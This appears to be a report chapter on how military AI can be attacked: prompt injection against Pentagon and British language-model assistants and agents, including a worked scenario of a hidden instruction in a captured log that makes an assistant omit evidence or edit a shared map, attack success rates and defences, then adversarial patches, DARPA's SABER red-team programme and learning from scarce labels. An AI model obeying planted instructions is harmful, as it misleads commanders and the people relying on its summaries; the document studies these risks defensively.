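An enemy can manipulate a language model by poisoning its training text. An enemy can also manipulate an untampered model through text it reads during use. In this second attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the model itself, only a way to get text into its input, and armed forces now feed their models a great deal of text from outside sources.

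### What armed forces use language models for

When the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal, it advertised that Gemini could retrieve material from documents and was "web-grounded against Google Search", meaning that the model can look up search results and base its answers on them (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). In June 2026 the Pentagon moved a search tool covering more than 50,000 policy documents to the portal. By then over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026). Graham (2026) reports a senior official's later figure of more than 2 million users in one week.

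Many of these people also build agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task. One official said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The early agents could use public sources and uploaded files but not internal email or shared document stores, according to an undated DefenseScoop article.

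Other projects come closer to combat. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists combining data and supporting decisions among the purposes. Another project, Agent Network, uses agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War stresses in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that these agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

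Anthropic's Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because of a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had acted illegally, Vincent reports. The head of the British armed forces nevertheless said in June that Claude had been central to US campaign planning in Iran (Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*).

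Britain's Chat-MoD drafts emails, summarises text and draws on internal and external sources, according to *Move over Chat GPT*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*. Knighton also described Project Asgard, in which soldiers in Estonia use agents and language models to make decisions faster, and a plan to automate some operational planning at the Permanent Joint Headquarters. He called Britain's current uses of AI "small scale and to some extent experimental".

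France offers all its civilian and military defence staff a platform named GenIAl.intradef, according to the Ministère des Armées (2025). The platform uses computers on the ministry's own network, according to the Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*. This helps keep French documents from leaking to a supplier but does not protect against instructions inside a document that a user uploads.

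### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model produces text one token at a time. Let $s$ be the developer's standing instructions, $u$ the user's request, and $d_1,\dots,d_n$ the documents that the software has fetched. The software joins them into a single sequence, and the model computes the probability of each next token $t_{k+1}$ from all of it:

$$P(t_{k+1}\mid s,\,u,\,d_1,\dots,d_n,\,t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

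Markers in the input sequence show where each part begins, and developers train their models to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in a document. But this priority is a learned tendency, like a detector's ability to recognise tanks. Nothing in the model's formula enforces it, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

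### From a planted passage to a commander

Suppose a brigade headquarters has collected 400 documents about an enemy force on the far side of a river, including captured files, local news and social media posts. An intelligence officer asks a language model assistant where the enemy is likely to cross. Twelve of the documents point to a site in the north, and five point to a site in the south.

The enemy plans to cross in the north and has prepared a vehicle maintenance log for its opponent to capture. Among the ordinary entries, the enemy has inserted an instruction for any software that reads the file to treat reports about the northern site as unreliable and leave them out. The instruction is written in white on a white background, so a person who opens the file sees only the log.

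The assistant converts every file to plain text, which removes the colours and makes the hidden passage look like the rest. The model cannot read all 400 documents at once, so a search program picks the 30 passages most similar to the officer's question. The enemy has anticipated this and filled the hidden passage with words about river crossings, so the program picks it. If the injection works, the model writes a fluent page about the southern site and does not mention the north.

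The officer checks the citations, and each leads to a real document that supports the sentence citing it. The summary's only error is an omission, which the officer could not find without searching the documents independently. The commander reads the summary and sends the reserve south.

Armies have long planted false papers on each other. A forged order pointing south might have had the same effect, but an analyst would weigh it against the other evidence. The hidden passage changes how the model treats that evidence, so one document can suppress twelve others. Planting the passage is also risky for the enemy, because an officer who discovers it learns which site the enemy wants to hide.

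### Seeding the open web

If the assistant searches the web, an enemy can manipulate it without getting a file captured, by publishing pages on subjects that military staff are likely to look up. The pages may contain hidden instructions, or just false claims that the model repeats. Some US service members already worry that GenAI.mil's default use of stored Google results could corrupt its answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

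Two studies produced different estimates of how well plain false claims manipulate commercial chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5 percent of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8 percent. They concluded that the chatbots cited these sites mainly where reliable sources were scarce.

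That conclusion is less comforting for an armed force than for the public. A question about a national election brings up thousands of competing pages, but one about the load limit of a bridge near a small town may bring up only three, two of which an enemy could have written.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

An assistant that can only write summaries does harm only if someone believes them. An agent can also use tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a shared map. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. A planted instruction can therefore cause an action, and the result can contain more planted text.

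If the brigade's assistant is also allowed to edit the shared map and request drone flights, the passage in the maintenance log could make it delete the markers at the northern site and cancel the next flight over it. Other agents that read the map would then plan from false information without having seen the log. The attack would mislead everyone who uses the map, not only the commander who receives a summary that omits the north.

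Theft of secrets is another risk. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an agent is exposed to it when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. GenAI.mil holds sensitive data and can search the web, so it matters whether it can also send information out. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reports expert warnings that prompt injection could enable espionage on the portal if an attacker compromises an account or workstation. These warnings are predictions, not reports of an actual attack.

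Some agents cannot avoid hostile text in their work. An agent that investigates an intrusion, for example, has to read files the intruder may have written. OpenAI says it is working with a NATO agency to provide models for reviewing software and investigating suspicious activity, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

### How often the attacks work

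In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does routine tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. The testers hid instructions in material the agent had to read. The best existing attack made the agent follow them in 11 percent of cases. New attacks the testers developed for this model raised the figure to 81 percent.

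The institute also repeated its attacks because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80 percent rate therefore suggests that the agent consistently resisted some of the attacks.

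Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows that the success of attacks depends heavily on what the agent does. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and could reason at length first, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but the unfavourable figures make them more credible. Companies and attackers have both changed their methods since, so the figures are a better guide to the general pattern than to current models.

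Unlike these testers, an enemy at war usually can't see the assistant's summaries, so it can't tell which of its attempts worked. But it can plant many documents at once and needs only one to succeed. It can also practise on the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which anyone can query. It is uncertain how well an attack developed on a public version would work on the military one, as with patches designed on a substitute detector.

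Defences against prompt injection have also been poorly tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

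### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The cheapest defence is to mark untrusted text clearly and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This reduces the model's usefulness only slightly, but it relies on the learned tendency that the attacker is trying to defeat.

A developer can also put a filter in front of the model to remove passages that look like instructions. Such a filter would work especially poorly on military documents such as captured orders, which consist largely of instructions. A strict filter would remove much of what the intelligence officer wants to read, and a lenient one would let through a planted passage written in the style of an order.

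A stronger approach restricts what untrusted text can influence, however the model interprets it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that would break a security rule, such as sending private data to an unknown address.

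CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, modestly fewer than the 84 percent completed by an undefended agent, but somebody also has to write and maintain its security rules. The design works less well when the right next step depends on what a document contains, which is common in intelligence work. It also does not prevent the attack on the brigade's first assistant, because the second model still reads the maintenance log and can write a distorted summary without breaking any rule about tools.

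To protect the summary, the assistant could process the 400 documents separately and fill in a fixed form for each, with entries such as place, date and type of equipment. Ordinary software would then count the reports for each site. The planted passage could falsify the form for the maintenance log but not the forms for the twelve northern reports. However, the officer would get a table instead of an analysis, and the assistant would miss any conclusion that depends on reading two documents together.

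GenAI.mil's users can now get a second and third opinion from other models, as Lopez notes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This offers less protection than it might seem to, because all three models may make the same mistake if they read the same planted passage.

### Limiting permissions and asking a person

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the brigade's assistant can read the shared map but not edit it, the passage in the log can't make it delete the markers. The early GenAI.mil agents were safer because they had no access to email or internal document stores. The same DefenseScoop article presented this lack of access as a shortcoming because it kept the agents from doing complex tasks. Agent Network is useful because its agents can read many internal systems.

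An agent can keep its tools if a person must approve its actions, but reviewers have limited time. Suppose each of 100,000 agents takes 20 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to check one. Checking every action would take about 8,300 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 1,000 people. The official who reported that number of agents also said that the Pentagon had lost many good staff and was using AI to make up for the loss.

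DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda that covers attacks on agents, suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest afterwards, because checking everything could cause "prohibitive latency". DARPA proposes this mainly to contain agents that develop unintended goals, but it would also limit the harm from prompt injection. An attacker would naturally respond by making the agent take actions that seem minor. Deleting one marker from a map would probably not count as high-stakes, although the marker may determine where the reserve is positioned.

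Human approval works best when the reviewer can see what is wrong. An officer asked to approve an email to an unknown address has a fair chance of stopping it, but a commander choosing between options that an agent has prepared can't reject the omission of another option. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders make every targeting decision therefore addresses unauthorised strikes more than manipulated advice.

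Checking the advice itself largely falls to individual users. The British Ministry of Defence leaves its staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). The ministry's leaders have promised to explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to test any model for any task (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). Such tests could measure how often a given assistant follows planted instructions, but they would not reveal whether a particular summary has left something out. An officer who reads all 400 documents to find out saves no time by using the assistant.

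## From the laboratory to the battlefield

DARPA doubts laboratory attacks because they assume access to the model and clean control of its input, and this objection applies to most of the results described so far. According to *SABER*, the web page of a DARPA programme to try such attacks on real vehicles, they have "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is only weak evidence of safety, because DARPA told prospective contractors in March 2025 that the Pentagon lacked the tools, procedures and test ranges to try the attacks.

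### What an attacker has to get right

An enemy who wants to hide vehicles from a drone's detector has to complete four steps:

1. **Learn about the model.** The enemy's engineers need the detector's parameters, or enough information to train a good substitute.
2. **Build the effect.** They compute a pattern and find a material that can carry it. DARPA suggests a glare-resistant printing material with accurate colours.
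3. **Deliver it.** Somebody has to put the pattern on each vehicle, possibly under fire, and replace it when it gets dirty or damaged.
4. **Have it work.** The pattern must survive distance, viewing angle, weather, glare, the movement of both drone and vehicle, and the camera's own processing.

If $p_k$ is the chance that step $k$ succeeds once the earlier steps have, the whole attack succeeds with probability

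$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

A white-box test on edited images assumes success at steps 1 and 3 and omits most of step 4. If an attack succeeds in 95 percent of such tests and each of the other three steps has a 70 percent chance of success, the enemy succeeds about a third of the time. These percentages are invented, and they overstate the difficulty in one respect, because an enemy who has copied a detector once can use that knowledge on hundreds of vehicles until the developers replace the model.

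In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier on thumbnail images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and attacked it with the one-step gradient method. Without an attack, the classifier was right 73 percent of the time.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
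|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

In this experiment, secrecy raised the model's score under attack by only ten points. However, the attacker could edit every pixel and trained the substitute model on very similar pictures, which probably made the substitute unusually good. Attacks transfer less reliably between actual detectors. The team also tried to exploit secrecy by splitting the training data into thirds and training a separate model on each, so that the owner could swap in a spare after a theft. This backfired, as these weaker models scored only 10 to 12 percent under the same black-box attack.

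### The SABER programme

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attempts all four steps against working vehicles. Contractors develop the attack techniques, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries out the attacks. Other DARPA contractors supply the vehicles and a working system for retraining the vehicles' models. The targets use only discriminative models.

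The programme has two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a goal and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, rotary-wing drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of about a week in months one, three, six and nine. The month-one experiment uses only existing techniques, to set a baseline.

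The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, another DARPA programme, since a bidder named it in a question and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. In a demonstration at Fort Knox, four RACER vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, while a person approved every engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. That approval would not protect against an attack that only slows the vehicles. Ground vehicles are also easier to attack with a printed pattern, because they follow fairly predictable paths, whereas a drone can approach from any direction.

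DARPA gives the red team no passwords, parameters or preinstalled backdoors, so it has to gain access as part of the attack. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team will receive general information about its target. The experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which apparently means that the attacker cannot query the model. DARPA also plans to test poisoned data, but does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on the data the red team plants. Both arrangements could help researchers put realistic values on steps that laboratory studies skip.

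The score for the red team's effectiveness takes account of performance, time and cost:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in month three, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine.

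Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack that slows the vehicle by 20 percent, with $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5, scores 1.54. The red team could meet its target of a 40 percent increase by slowing the vehicle by 57 percent for the same time and cost, or by keeping the slowdown at 20 percent and cutting $T$ and $C$ to about 0.13 each. Knowing that the team had met its target would therefore not be enough to tell how much the vehicle had slowed. Unlike laboratory success rates, the formula does penalise attacks whose effect is too small to justify their time and cost. With these weights, a team that did nothing would score 2, more than the original attack.

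Three awards are public. DARPA gave BAE Systems $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, and BidPulsar, a procurement database, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin on the same date. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May for attacks in the physical world. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in finding vulnerabilities and not in defence, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. Some coverage, such as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), gives the impression that SABER pays for protection.

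Lockheed Martin's contract runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov, another procurement database. If the programme follows its original timetable from the February awards, the first exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027. On that schedule, at most two of the eight experiments would have taken place by early October 2026, and DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

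### A Jeep in the desert

Until SABER's results appear, RAND's field test is among the better guides to the last two steps. Zhang and colleagues imagined a force that searches for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software sifts the data, and people check what it finds. To test the camera component, the team filmed a Jeep Wrangler from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with printed patches attached to the Jeep or laid along its route. They had optimised the patches with full knowledge of three detectors.

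The patches cut detection almost to zero when they were edited into images. Printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the published examples show detectors reporting the Jeep as two objects instead of missing it, so a person checking the detections would still have seen a Jeep.

A badly designed tracking system can do harm when it treats one object as two, as RAND's account of a fatal accident suggests. An experimental Uber car struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but an enemy who could make a similar tracker keep changing an object's label might achieve as much as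 one who hid the object completely.

The 100-foot limit is specific to this test. None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for deserts, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building. Du and colleagues' roof sheet still lowered a detector's scores from 60 metres (about 200 feet). The number of pixels the patch covers matters more than altitude alone, and that number also depends on the lens.

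This also weakens the RAND team's larger claim that hiding from aircraft at operational distances would take patches at least the size of football fields. A surveillance camera with a lens long enough to show a Jeep clearly will show a patch on the Jeep about as clearly. The claim fits a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, and Zhang and colleagues recommend building such detectors for this reason. They also recommend running several models at different image scales, since a patch is unlikely to fool all of them.

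The RAND scenario involves surveillance from a distance, whereas a small attack drone has to fly through the last 100 feet, where the printed patches had an effect. At 20 metres per second, that would take about 1.5 seconds. The RAND team did not test whether a patch could make a drone miss so late in its approach.

### Cheaper ways to fool the same software

RAND's main argument against gradient attacks is that an enemy often has a simpler method that works better. The clearest support comes from its test of software that identifies speakers in intercepted audio. On Mandarin recordings, the software averaged 82 percent accuracy. A well-known gradient attack, which adds noise too faint for people to notice, lowered this to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. Reducing the sampling rate by only 10 percent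 lowered accuracy considerably, although listeners could not hear the difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gradient attack's designers had aimed it at transcription software, on which it worked every time in digital tests. But the attack failed once the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that fooled speaker recognition over the air in 70 to 100 percent of tests. Laboratory tests of this kind usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

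For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send a radar's signal straight back and appear as bright spots. Putting a one-foot-wide reflector on each vehicle reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model. But the score returned to 56 percent after the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, and a bright spot may draw attention to a vehicle that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect, which suggests that reflectors alone would also make poor decoys for this detector.

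An enemy with a transmitter could instead insert false objects into the radar image. These would fool human analysts as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues see no reason for the enemy to limit itself to signals that fool only the software.

An attacker can also break into the computers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), citing work by Apruzzese and colleagues, concludes that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access to the network. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on US Air Force systems, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. The RAND study does not consider this route, so its reassuring conclusion does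 not apply to an enemy who is already inside the network.

Deception worked in war before machine learning existed. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) tell of a US tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading its crews to destroy ten of their own vehicles. They adapted the story from a real event in which the tanks had no such system. They use it to warn about machine learning, but it also shows how much an enemy can achieve by deception without computing anything.

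Attackers still have reasons to target the model. A patch that works gives the operator no warning, whereas smoke and jamming reveal that something is wrong. Jamming is also becoming less useful. The drones in SABER's second exercise come from work on autonomy that lets a drone finish its mission after jamming has cut off its operator. An enemy has to blind such a drone, deceive it or shoot it down.

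### Tyres and stripes in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have changed the appearance of their equipment in ways that might confuse software. A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels airbase with car tyres on its wings and fuselage, and The Defense Post (2024) reports tyres on several other bombers and fighters. By October 2024, bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

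The tyres are well documented, but their purpose is inferred. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remarks as confirmation, but she was an informed observer without access to Russian orders. Image matching means comparing the view ahead with a stored picture. Older missiles can do this without a neural network, so the tyres may not be a response to machine learning. The War Zone had earlier suggested that the tyres might also break up the aircraft's infrared signature, and noted that nobody knew how well they worked.

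A more recent case has a stronger link to machine learning. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that in June 2026, as Ukraine expanded an AI-assisted drone campaign against Russian logistics, observers saw Russian military vehicles painted in vivid stripes. The university's Todd Humphreys explained that the stripes make a vehicle unlike anything in the classifier's training images. Painting them on is a way to cause a distribution shift deliberately, without any knowledge of the model. Humphreys added that a given design would not work for long, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

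His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect. That would require comparing how often the same drone software finds striped and plain vehicles under similar conditions. Ukraine's developers may well have the footage to do this, but they have good reason to keep the result from Russia.

Decoys work in the opposite way, by making software report things that are not there. The RAND team left them out for lack of time and money, but warned that if people have to check every detection, enough false ones will take up all their time or lead them to ignore the software. Suppose analysts can check 500 detections a day, 50 real vehicles are in view, and the enemy sets out 1,000 decoys that the software reports as vehicles. Checking detections in random order, the analysts would reach only about 24 of the real vehicles. Even a decoy that an analyst recognises at a glance takes some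 time to check. But each decoy the analysts identify gives the developers another labelled example for retraining.

### Research that an opponent could use

Chinese universities openly publish work that could help an armed force counter an enemy's models. Zhu and colleagues' heat-blocking clothing came from Tsinghua University, and researchers at ShanghaiTech University led the work on FAKEBOB. Universities elsewhere do similar research, and such papers prove that a technique exists but don't prove that the Chinese armed forces plan to use it. If the usual explanation for Russia's striped vehicles is right, they are better evidence of intent, because a force at war painted them.

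Published research is a poor guide to what an opponent can do in secret. SABER is largely classified, and Chinese or Russian counterparts would presumably be too. Both countries' skill at breaking into networks is better established. Waltzman and Szayna quote a 2019 US Navy review, which found that China and Russia were carrying out cyber operations "at scale" while the United States was often unable to defend itself. An enemy with that ability could steal a model's parameters, and so complete the first of the four steps, without any original research on machine learning.

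### Which attacks look practical

An attack looks practical now if a poorly informed enemy can mount it with ordinary materials and benefit even if it works only some of the time. Unusual paint, objects on aircraft, decoys and degraded radio audio all qualify, although nobody has published measurements of their effect on fielded military software. Prompt injection nearly qualifies, because planting a document is easy and commercial agents have often followed planted instructions in tests. It is unknown whether military assistants do so as often.

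Tampering with a model or its training data is practical for a state that can already enter the right network. Such an intruder could also do more destructive things, as noted in the RAND study, so tampering makes most sense when the enemy wants to keep its access and leave the damage unnoticed. No one has proven that an attacker could get a backdoor into a fielded detector and trigger it in battle. IARPA's TrojAI programme did not test this; it tested ways of finding backdoors in models its own staff had prepared.

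Printed patches computed from gradients remain unproven against distant surveillance, and the evidence from the Jeep is discouraging for an attacker. They are more concerning at short range, for example beside a road that an autonomous vehicle is likely to take, and SABER's first exercise could test them at that range. There is even less public evidence for attacks that use emissions to disturb a sensor subtly, since DARPA only suggests that contractors might develop them.

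How long an attack keeps working may matter as much as its initial success rate. Zhang and colleagues think that updating a model against a known trick is often trivial, and estimate that distributing the new software takes hours. But they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks. How soon the attack is noticed depends partly on luck, because the software raises no alarm when it misses a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field. Repainting a truck is much easier, and a crew could do it in less time than the opponent needs to collect and label thousands of pictures of the new design.

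## Learning from scarce military data

While companies that work with everyday photographs can label millions of examples, an armed force may have only a few dozen pictures of a new enemy vehicle. A model trained on so few pictures is usually less accurate and easier to manipulate.

### Why labels are scarce

Some of the things an armed force most wants to detect rarely appear in its sensor data. An enemy hides new equipment and may own little of it. If one drone frame in 10,000 shows a certain air-defence vehicle, analysts have to search 10 million frames, or about 93 hours of video, to find 1,000 examples. Many of those will be nearly identical frames of the same few vehicles.

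Secrecy makes each label more expensive. Companies often pay many people online to label pictures cheaply. DARPA's *LwLL*, the web page of a programme to reduce the need for labels, says this is often impossible with sensitive data. It also says that labelling such data can cost up to 100 times as much and take up to 50 times as long, but doesn't explain the figures. At those rates, pictures that a company could label in a week for $1,000 would cost an armed force $100,000 and take almost a year. The labellers must also be able to tell one armoured vehicle from another.

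The labels may not stay useful for long. DARPA warns that adapting a model to a new sensor or viewpoint can take nearly as many labels as training it from scratch. Conditions change often in war, with new seasons and terrain, replacement cameras and enemies who repaint their trucks.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), a study from a research centre that MIT runs for the Pentagon, charted uses of AI by the amount of labelled data available and the consequences of a wrong action. Advertising has plenty of labelled data and little at stake, whereas in military and intelligence work people can die if a system confidently recommends the wrong action. *AI Study* (Martinez, 2019), a later briefing by one of the study's leaders, says national security differs from commerce partly because labelled data is limited and an adversary takes countermeasures. It calls the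 lack of labels a big impediment to progress in the Pentagon.

The shortage is uneven, though. Project Maven's developers had millions of labelled images. An armed force can probably get enough pictures of ordinary trucks and buildings, but is more likely to run short when the target or the sensor is new.

### Starting from a trained model

The most common remedy is transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from plentiful data. In its simplest form it works as follows:

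1. Take a network that someone has trained on a large public collection of photographs.
2. Remove its last layer, which assigns the public collection's categories.
3. Run each labelled military image through the remaining layers, which turn it into a list of features.
4. Train a new last layer to assign the military categories from those features.

ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters before its last layer and produces 2,048 features. A new last layer for ten types of vehicle has only 20,490 parameters, so it can be trained on far fewer examples. Developers with more labelled examples can also fine-tune the earlier layers.

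Few-shot learning aims to make do with a handful of examples per category. One simple method averages the features of the $K$ examples of each category $k$ and assigns a new image $x$ to the category with the nearest average:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i^{(k)}),\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_k\ \lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that produces the features. Researchers once expected the best results from meta-learning, which trains $f$ on many small practice tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

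*LATERAL* (Arbelle, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023), IBM's final report on its work for DARPA, compares ways of adapting models first trained on everyday photographs to medical, aerial and farm images. Simple fine-tuning beat the leading meta-learning methods by 12.8 percent in average accuracy, and in some cases meta-learning did worse than a network with random weights. The average covers all three kinds of image, so the advantage on aerial images alone could be larger or smaller.

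### Using unlabelled and simulated data

Armed forces have far more footage than labels, and self-supervised learning can train a network on footage that nobody has labelled. IBM used a method called DINO, which makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. One copy of the network (the student) processes one version and a second copy (the teacher) processes the other. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, while the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. To match outputs across many such pairs, the network has to learn features that survive the alterations, such as an object's shape.

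Language models can learn in a similar way by restoring damaged sentences. IBM built its translation system for DARPA on a model trained this way in 50 languages. In early tests of translation from Sinhala, when few translated examples were available, the system beat IBM's previous one by an average of more than 27 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The previous system had learned only from translated text, none of it in a language related to Sinhala.

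The system did less well on Hungarian, which was not among the 50 languages, and in some tests it did worse than a baseline. A vision model might similarly do less well on a vehicle that never appeared in its unlabelled footage.

Developers can also combine labelled and unlabelled images. In one of IBM's methods, a teacher network predicts the category of each unlabelled image, and a student network learns to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. On the medical, aerial and farm images, this beat the previous best method by 4.4 percent with one labelled example per category and by 3.6 percent with five. *TAGLETS* (2021), which DARPA also sponsored, used unlabelled data and related public data to train several models by different methods, then condensed them into one. It reported better results than the leading methods of the time.

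When labels are expensive, the choice of images to label also matters. Active learning uses the model to select the images whose labels should improve it most, often those it classifies with the least confidence. If one frame in 1,000 shows the vehicle, 2,000 randomly chosen frames will contain about two examples. If a rough detector can narrow the pool to frames where one in ten shows the vehicle, labelling 2,000 of them will yield about 200. But selecting by uncertainty will miss a new vehicle that the model classifies as a truck with high confidence. Active learning is also not always necessary, since IBM's translation system used randomly chosen examples.

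Simulated images come with labels, because the type of vehicle is set before the program draws it. No single set of lighting, backgrounds and angles suits every task, so IBM built Task2Sim, a system that chooses these settings for each task. Across 20 varied tasks, pretraining on its images was competitive with pretraining on real photographs.

Simulated training pictures seem to have helped less with views from above. IBM's final image classifier averaged the outputs of four networks, one of which was trained on simulated pictures. Removing that network lowered accuracy considerably on a set of everyday photographs but only slightly on satellite images. Simulating a secret enemy vehicle is harder still, because the designers first have to find out what it looks like, including its heat pattern if the drone carries a thermal camera.

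### DARPA's Learning with Less Labels programme

DARPA tried to advance all of these methods together in its Learning with Less Labels programme. According to DARPA's *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines* (2018), Wade Shen, the programme's first manager, wanted to cut the number of labels needed to train a model by a factor of a million, so that a model could learn from one image instead of a million. The programme also aimed to adapt existing models with about 100 labels instead of millions.

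DARPA's 2018 call for proposals, *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)*, set out 36 months of work in two equal phases. One group of teams would build learning algorithms, and another would prove mathematically how few labels a given problem requires. DARPA would supply at least 400 practice problems. In the tests, the algorithms would have to work without human help. They could use unlimited unlabelled data and approved public datasets and models, and could choose which examples to have labelled. The table gives the targets for images.

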